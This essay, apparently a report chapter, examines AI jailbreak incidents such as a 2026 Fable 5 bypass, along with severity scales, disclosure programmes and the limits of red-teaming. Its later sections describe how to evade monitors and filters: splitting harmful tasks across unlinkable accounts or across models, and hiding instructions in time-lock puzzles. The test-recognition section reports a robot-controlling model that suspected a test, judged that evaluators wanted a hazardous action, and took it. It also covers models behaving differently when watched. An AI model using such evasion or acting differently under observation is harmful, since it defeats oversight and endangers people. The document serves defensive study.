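| Block it for now | Send every question about addresses to staff | Make the filter stricter, or reroute the subject to a weaker model |
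| Repair it | Make the lookup tool check who owns the order | Retrain the filter or the model on many versions of the attack |
| Test the repair | Try reworded emails, then a week of ordinary ones | Try new variants, then harmless requests |
| Search the logs | Look for replies that contain other people's addresses | Look for earlier uses by any account |
| Tell others | Affected customers, the regulator and the model's supplier | Other developers, business customers and perhaps governments |

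Failing to reproduce a reported bypass proves little, because a model's replies to the same prompt can vary. If a bypass works one time in 20, five tries will miss it 77% of the time. A tester would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The shop should start searching its logs as soon as it confirms the leak, even though that step comes late in the table. Old logs may expire, and evidence of earlier leaks would make the problem more serious. Under European data protection law, a company also generally has 72 hours after learning of a leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

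A temporary block can be crude, but someone should set a date for removing it. Otherwise blocks accumulate with each report, and the product slowly gets worse for honest users.

The shop's ownership check stops this leak no matter how the next email is worded. Retraining a filter only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, so the developer should test the retrained filter on variants of the attack that were not in the training data.

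### How a bypass took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

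Their report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

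Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, on 26 June, when the government let a set of American organisations use it again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. According to CNAS, the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Officials also reportedly demanded that no bypass remain possible. Anthropic thinks that is probably impossible for any model, and still said so on the day the controls ended.

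At first, Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence". It then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. The same vulnerabilities turned out to be within reach of many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

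Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, had reviewed parts of the Amazon report. She thought it showed ordinary defensive work and no jailbreak.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Because of the "safety margin" in Fable 5's filters, someone can bypass them without gaining much that is dangerous. A safeguard could therefore have failed, as the government said, even if the output was harmless, as Moussouris said.

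Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence about the danger, but Anthropic ran it on its own product while trying to get that product back on sale. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that the same technique could have produced something harder to get elsewhere.

The government's response still looks out of proportion to what is publicly known. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale after the UK AI Security Institute broke its safeguards in about six hours. Before Fable 5's launch, the same institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, which CNAS found in the model card that Anthropic published with Fable 5. The government could hardly have been surprised that a bypass existed, so its decision should have depended on what the new one added.

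### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't say so in its announcement. The figure applies only to the reported technique, and Anthropic gave no rate for variants.

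Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier, introduced as the repair, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Even a small increase would be noticeable. If the classifier wrongly flagged one extra request in 1,000, a programmer who sent 200 requests a day would have about an 18% chance of an extra interruption each day. A Resilient Cyber writer triggered Fable 5's filters simply by asking it for recent research on jailbreaks.

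Requests that the new filter blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which was also able to find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it, so the filter probably kept very little from attackers, at least for the flaws in the report. It may have been worth adding to get the model back, but it is hard to justify as a security measure.

### Anthropic's severity scale, axis by axis

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how severe the bypass was, so Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 for informative findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

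Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond already available tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that could do severe damage and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes.

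Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation measures how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack. It covers skill with language models, while skill in hacking falls under capability gain. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high, and one that takes many retries and careful prompting scores low.

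Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The score is highest for a technique that is already public and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret.

The total score sets a minimum severity level. Staff can raise the level, for example if there is no quick repair or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding, but they can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

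Two hypothetical findings show how the axes combine. In the first, a skilled researcher spends two weeks getting a model to find one difficult flaw in a little-used accounting program, and reports it privately. No other public model finds the flaw. In the second, someone posts a short text on a public forum that makes the same model write expert-level attack tools for almost any target on the first try.

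| Axis | Narrow finding | Universal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above zero, but an attacker still has to write the exploit | 4 |
| Breadth | 0, because it concerns one vulnerability | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | 0, while the researcher keeps it secret | Full marks |

The narrow finding would probably rate near the bottom of the scale and the universal one near the top, but small changes in the facts can move either a long way. If the flaw in the narrow finding were in software that runs on most of the world's web servers, staff could raise its level because of that single output. The universal text would be rated CJS-0 if it worked only on an old model and any free model could write the same tools, even though the old model's safeguards had failed completely. The developer should still repair that failure, because the same text may work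 on its next, more capable model.

Based on Anthropic's account, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would seem to score zero for capability gain, and so CJS-0 overall. The company therefore had an interest in the rule that produces this result. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak matters for what it adds to an attacker's abilities. But someone other than the developer should compare the model with others, since the whole score can depend on that comparison.

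Another problem is that a company can lower a finding's score on the discoverability axis by persuading the researcher to stay silent, but the score will jump if the finding becomes public. Developers would do better to base repair plans on the score a jailbreak would have if it were public.

### Rival scales and who should own them

CNAS wants the US government to judge jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent. It is the useful addition to Anthropic's draft, which doesn't score it separately. Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting material is, and diffusion means how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The government would then base its response on the result, from requiring a patch, through checking users' identities, to cutting off public access.

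Resilient Cyber mainly criticises Anthropic's scale for leaving out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far less damage in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar weakness, and organisations that used it to decide what to fix first often chose badly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a method that takes more account of context. The refund shop would have to account for its own context. A jailbreak that is critical for a model's developer may hardly matter to the shop, while a trick that only gets £90 refunds could cost it a great deal.

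Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the standard, and suggests merging it with AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, but the concern about independence is reasonable because companies that maintain the scale also have products that it will rate.

So far the large developers have kept control. The draft was public by 3 July, when SecurityBrief UK reported on it. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, so this is probably the same project with more companies involved.

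Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body took over jailbreak scoring, Resilient Cyber's objection would apply to it too.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

A severity scale is of little use if nobody receives the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the companies' reporting routes that August. Both find jailbreaks themselves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so it might benefit from some of the changes they propose.

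| Developer and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | No secrecy agreement and no payment. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty for accepted researchers | Paid, but they may not disclose even repaired jailbreaks without consent |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty for accepted researchers | Paid, but secrecy covers all prompts, replies, findings and messages |
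| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Jailbreaks are outside its bounty |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Its vulnerability programme excludes them |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a report like that should have reached a person.

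Anthropic's two programmes set strict terms for biological and chemical weapons and generous ones for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put this down to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to a difference in risk. Pressure probably mattered, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme in the same post as Fable 5's return. But there is also a good reason for the difference, because defenders can use a published software flaw to protect themselves, whereas instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the filter.

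The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades the developers independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers the quality of a company's own tests as well as outside input, so it is only a rough guide to how well the company handles reports.

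### Secrecy and the fear of being sued

Companies want jailbreaks kept secret until they are repaired, because criminals can use a published one the same day. The dispute is about what researchers may say after the repair, and to whom. In conventional software security, researchers have usually kept a flaw secret for a few months while the maker repaired it, then published it. They could also warn other affected companies privately in the meantime. The bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks set no end date for secrecy.

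Moussouris has criticised secrecy agreements in bug bounties more generally. She questions why a researcher would sign one to report a company's flaws to it with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one Hacker News commenter seemed to agree, writing that the work suited them well but that signing the agreement was a lot to ask.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but let researchers describe a finding in general terms after a repair or a deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This is a good compromise for most jailbreaks. The deadline is its weak point, because a retrained filter, unlike most software patches, may leave close variants of an attack working. Even a general description could then help attackers find those variants, so the developer should have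 to test for them before the deadline.

How long a repair takes is disputed. Google argues that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides. Anthropic had a new filter within three weeks, but it targeted one technique and interrupted a larger number of honest users.

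Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful output usually breaks a company's terms of use. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. That promise may not clearly cover jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them. A researcher could lose an account or face legal action for reporting a problem that the company needs to know about.

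Companies may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this legal risk encourages some developers to ignore reports, but they have no direct evidence, and understaffing could also explain unanswered emails.

Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. By that reasoning, its unpaid cyber programme will attract people who want to help or get credit, but will do little to persuade anyone who has found a buyer to report a jailbreak instead.

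### Telling the other companies

Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so one reported to a single developer may also work on other developers' models. Current bounty terms don't make clear whether a researcher who has told one company may warn another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those related to weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this arrangement.

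Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse to which a researcher would report a finding once. The clearinghouse would grade the finding, warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, allow a limited time for repairs, and then help the researcher publish. It would also publish how long each company took. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, although developers can still ignore them.

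Independent grading would also help with conflicts of interest. Developers now grade reports about their own products, often by rules that researchers can't see, and have a reason to play down serious failures. Researchers have a reason to exaggerate them, because a higher severity grade brings more money and attention. Publishing the rules and allowing appeals to an outside reviewer would restrain both sides.

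CNAS would give much of this work to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce attacks, test them on other models and authorise publication. That could have settled the Fable 5 dispute faster, because officials would have had their own results before they acted. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and may sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Any central collection of working jailbreaks would also be a target for theft. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them.

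The refund shop can publish a page on its website about security reports. The page should give an address for reports that a person reads every day, say which tests the shop allows, and promise not to pursue anyone who keeps to those tests. When a report concerns the model, the shop should pass it to the model's supplier, because other shops probably rent the same model.

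## What red-teaming cannot establish

If the refund shop fixes the leak of customers' addresses and its tester finds nothing in another two weeks of testing, the shop still can't conclude that the agent is secure. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, as CSET reported after its workshop, yet people often treat the result as a guarantee. Even 1,000 failed attempts can't rule out a small success rate. Officials reportedly demanded over Fable 5 that no bypass remain possible, and no test could have met that demand.

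Red-teaming cannot prove that a system has no vulnerabilities, but it can be useful without that proof. If capable testers search for a vulnerability and fail, the result shows roughly how much effort similar attackers would need, and needing that much effort may be enough to deter them. CSET suggests also attacking a version of the same model without safeguards. If testers fail against both versions, the model may lack the ability they were looking for, and the test shows little about the safeguards.

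### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A tester who looks only for forbidden answers will miss an attack in which every answer is allowed. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a "mosaic" attack. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also uses, and someone who knows how they fit together can ask for each in a separate conversation. Because the attacker must already know how to combine the pieces, the method helps most when they are hard to make and easy to assemble.

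The pieces of a harmful task can also come from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had Claude 3 Opus write secure code and a weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, add a deliberate flaw. The pair succeeded on 43% of tasks, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone, the largest gap in the study. Another open model, Mistral 7B, succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with help from Opus. Opus never wrote anything malicious, so a red team testing only Opus would have found nothing to report.

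The obvious defence is a monitor that analyses many requests together. *Magnet* (2026) describes a way to track capabilities that accumulate across sessions, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes retrieving related earlier queries before assessing a new one. Such monitors can work well if the service can tell which requests belong together.

An attacker can evade monitoring by splitting a harmful task across several unconnected accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful program. They may belong to three honest programmers or to one criminal who combines the answers on his own computer. The service receives the same words at the same times from the same accounts in both cases, so any monitor that relies on these must treat them alike. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies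 on 91 such tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A policy could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the policies hadn't seen before, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

Sun and colleagues included only tasks that split neatly into permissible parts, so the figure doesn't describe misuse in general. Their result still affects which safeguards a developer should choose. A better classifier won't help against such tasks, but it might help to tighten identity checks, make new accounts expensive, or control how people can use the answers. A red team can help by measuring how many unconnected accounts it can open in a day.

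### Changing systems and departing testers

A red-team result can go out of date when the developer changes the product, as SecureBio saw during its study. This can also happen even if the product stays the same, because a newly released model from another company may supply the missing part of an attack. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the product is on sale, with testers searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks as a criminal would. A standing bounty can provide some of this testing.

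Testers also have less time than attackers, and different motives. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, though two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. Testers must also obey the law, so they can't buy stolen identities to find out how quickly a banned criminal would return.

Clymer and colleagues would pay testers large sums for success, exclude anyone with shares in the company, and ask experts to adjust the results to account for illegal methods. I find this convincing for amateur attackers, because a well-paid professional who knows how the safeguards work should do better than a lone novice. I find it much less convincing for state-backed groups, which can assign a whole team to one product for a year.

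### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking such recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Researchers usually detect this recognition by reading the model's reasoning. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there.

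*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a blatant hazard may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. Suspicion also did not always make the model careful. In one episode, the model noted that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

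Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence, but their results conflict. When Anthropic suppressed this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of open-weight models cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on those models' answers.

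A model's ability to recognize tests mainly threatens conclusions about its own refusals and about how agents behave. A separate text classifier isn't affected, because it gives the same words the same score whether a tester or a criminal typed them. Testers can reduce the risk by building scenarios from real logs instead of inventing them.

### Can a filter judge meaning?

Glukhov and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments that a filter can't reliably judge text by its meaning. One concerns programs, and has three premises:

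1. The filter judges a program by what it does, not by how its text looks.
2. The filter allows some behaviours and forbids others.
3. The program can be any program at all, with no limit on its length or memory.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only perfect sorting. A filter can still refuse every program it can't confirm is harmless, though it will also refuse many harmless ones.

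The other argument does cover texts of limited length. Its premises are:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.
2. The model can apply any code that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the reply, and doesn't know which codes the user can decode.

Suppose the filter allows a reply *x* and forbids a reply *y*. Some encoding turns *y* into *x*, so *x* could be *y* in disguise. To block *y* in every disguise, the filter must also forbid *x*, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to every allowed reply, so the filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

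The proof is valid, but it treats a possible disguise as certain. A bread recipe could be coded weapon instructions, but it is overwhelmingly likely to be just a recipe, and a filter may reasonably act on that probability. The other premises can fail too. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, although they make fewer when they have tools that run programs. Exchange filters read the request as well as the reply, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result doesn't cover them. They didn't consider probes. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with controls on who can access which tools and data.

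### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from computing power. A filter has to be cheaper than the model it protects, or the company might as well use the filter in place of the model. They assume that:

1. The filter does much less computation than the model and, once in use, can't see inside it.
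2. Innocent prompts vary a great deal, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a long calculation.

One well-known puzzle requires the solver to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The number *n* is the product of two secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and that adding computers doesn't help. If *t* is a billion, a model that can do a billion steps will open the message, but a filter limited to a million steps won't.

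Ball and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, harmful prompts for at least one model can be written so that no filter with less computing time than the model can distinguish them from harmless ones. The prompts hide their instructions in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve.

The theorem establishes that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues built their model to find and obey hidden messages, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the proof supports. But the underlying weakness is real. In a separate experiment described by Quanta, researchers disguised requests in a form that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could read but their filters couldn't.

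The theorem's assumptions also suggest where defences might work. The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's internal activations. It also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but only if the filter checks every prompt. The second stage of a two-stage design doesn't meet that condition.

Checking the output doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Ball and colleagues construct another case in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful replies, even if it has more computing power than the model. That result depends on harm that is hard to see in the text, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, so it has less bearing on weapon instructions in plain English.

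*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a broader claim by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any fixed set of rules leaves some mathematical truths unprovable. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that his proof shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. I don't think it does. The statement he shows to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that would print a forbidden prompt. A filter can block the prompt without computing that length, and a filter that blocked everything would block it too. His practical advice is sound without the theorem. He recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

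### Other models, and models that anyone can alter

Even perfect safeguards on one product wouldn't limit the total risk, because attackers can use another product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of a jailbreak at $58 for one model and over $14,000 for another. An attacker who could use either would have paid $58, even if the higher price had doubled.

A benchmark of undisguised harmful requests can miss serious weaknesses in a model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's May 2026 test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every undisguised harmful request, so it would have scored perfectly on such a benchmark. The testers then tried three attacks on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every subject. The slowest attack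 took about two and a half hours to prepare. The fastest took about 15 minutes because it reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The attacks left the model almost as capable as before at biology, chemistry and coding.

A company that releases a model's weights can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported similar weaknesses in models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune, though those models are now old.

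CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its abilities about eight months behind the leading models. If that gap persists, strong safeguards on a leading model may keep a given ability from most attackers for less than a year. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to repair software or prepare treatments. But the experiment by Jones and colleagues complicates this argument, because attackers can use a well-guarded model for the difficult, harmless-looking part of an attack and a weaker model to finish it.

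### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argued that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and governments offer it as the answer to every risk. Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. All six exercises they reviewed found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of what they had found, and none disclosed its full costs. Developers often didn't explain what they had changed afterwards, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes were adequate. Feffer and colleagues also argued that employees who test a model may never recommend blocking its release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it.

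The review did not conclude that red-teaming is useless. In every case, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The review also relied on public documents, so companies may have done more in private than it could show. Practice has since improved in at least one respect. According to FAR.AI, one leading developer recently delayed a launch until it could add stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

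Red-teaming is theatre if its results can't change a decision, however skilled the testers are. That charge still applies to any company that can't name a result that would have stopped its release.

### A safety case in small numbers

The most constructive answer is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind, covering misuse by lone novices with less than $30,000. It uses red-team results to estimate how much harm a product adds.

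The method begins with a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Testers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how the number of answers grows with the hours spent. Suppose each answer takes 2.5 hours, and a separate team finds that replacing banned accounts adds 1.5 hours per answer. The total is then four hours per answer.

Suppose also that an attacker with an unguarded model would use 20 answers in a 40-hour week. With safeguards, those 20 answers take another 80 hours, so a week's useful work now takes three weeks. In general, if *r* is the number of answers, Q the number used per week and E(r) the time spent getting past the safeguards, then

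p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the chance of success after a given time. An attacker who spends 27 weeks on a guarded model has the same chance as one who spends nine weeks on an unguarded model.

The developer also needs to know how many people will try, and how soon they give up. The figures below are invented.

| Attackers give up after | Attackers per year | Success without the product | With the product, unguarded | With the product, guarded |
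|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 9 weeks | 25 | 0.4% | 10% | 1% |
| 27 weeks | 5 | 4% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.75 |

The guarded product adds 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 successful attacks a year. If each does £2 million of damage, the added harm is £900,000 a year, compared with £9.8 million for the unguarded product. A developer that had set its limit at £1 million could release the guarded product.

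The conclusion is sensitive to how many people try, which red-teaming does not measure. If 200 people try each year instead of 100, the added harm doubles to £1.8 million and the product fails, even though every red-team result is the same.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Hours needed to get each answer | Red team |
| Extra hours caused by bans | A separate red team, with expert estimates for illegal methods |
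| Chance of success for a given amount of useful work | Capability tests and expert estimates |
| Number of attackers, their patience and the damage | Expert estimates |
| Time needed to notice and repair a new jailbreak | Continued testing, practice drills and the developer's record |

The response time matters because someone may publish a universal jailbreak after release. In the example, the added harm would then rise towards the unguarded rate of about £800,000 a month, but not at once, because each attack takes weeks to prepare. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, three months passed before the risk crossed the limit, so a promise to fix problems within one month was enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

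The calculation is a self-described "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that safeguards affect attackers only by slowing them down, and that the AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Cautious estimates can compensate for some of the uncertainty, but if every estimate is very cautious, the method will rate safe products as unsafe. I would still rather see a company publish a rough calculation than a bare success rate, because critics can then dispute its individual estimates. Someone outside the company should check both the limit and the expert estimates, since the company could otherwise choose them to suit its launch date.

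The column for success without the product has to include help from every other model that attackers can use. Suppose a free model with weak safeguards raised the expected successes in that column from 0.3 to 0.75. The guarded product would then appear to add none, and its safety case would pass more easily, even though expected successes had more than doubled.

The refund shop has an easier calculation than a developer worried about biological weapons, because refund fraud is common. The shop can estimate from its records how many people made false claims last year, how long they kept trying and how much each one cost.
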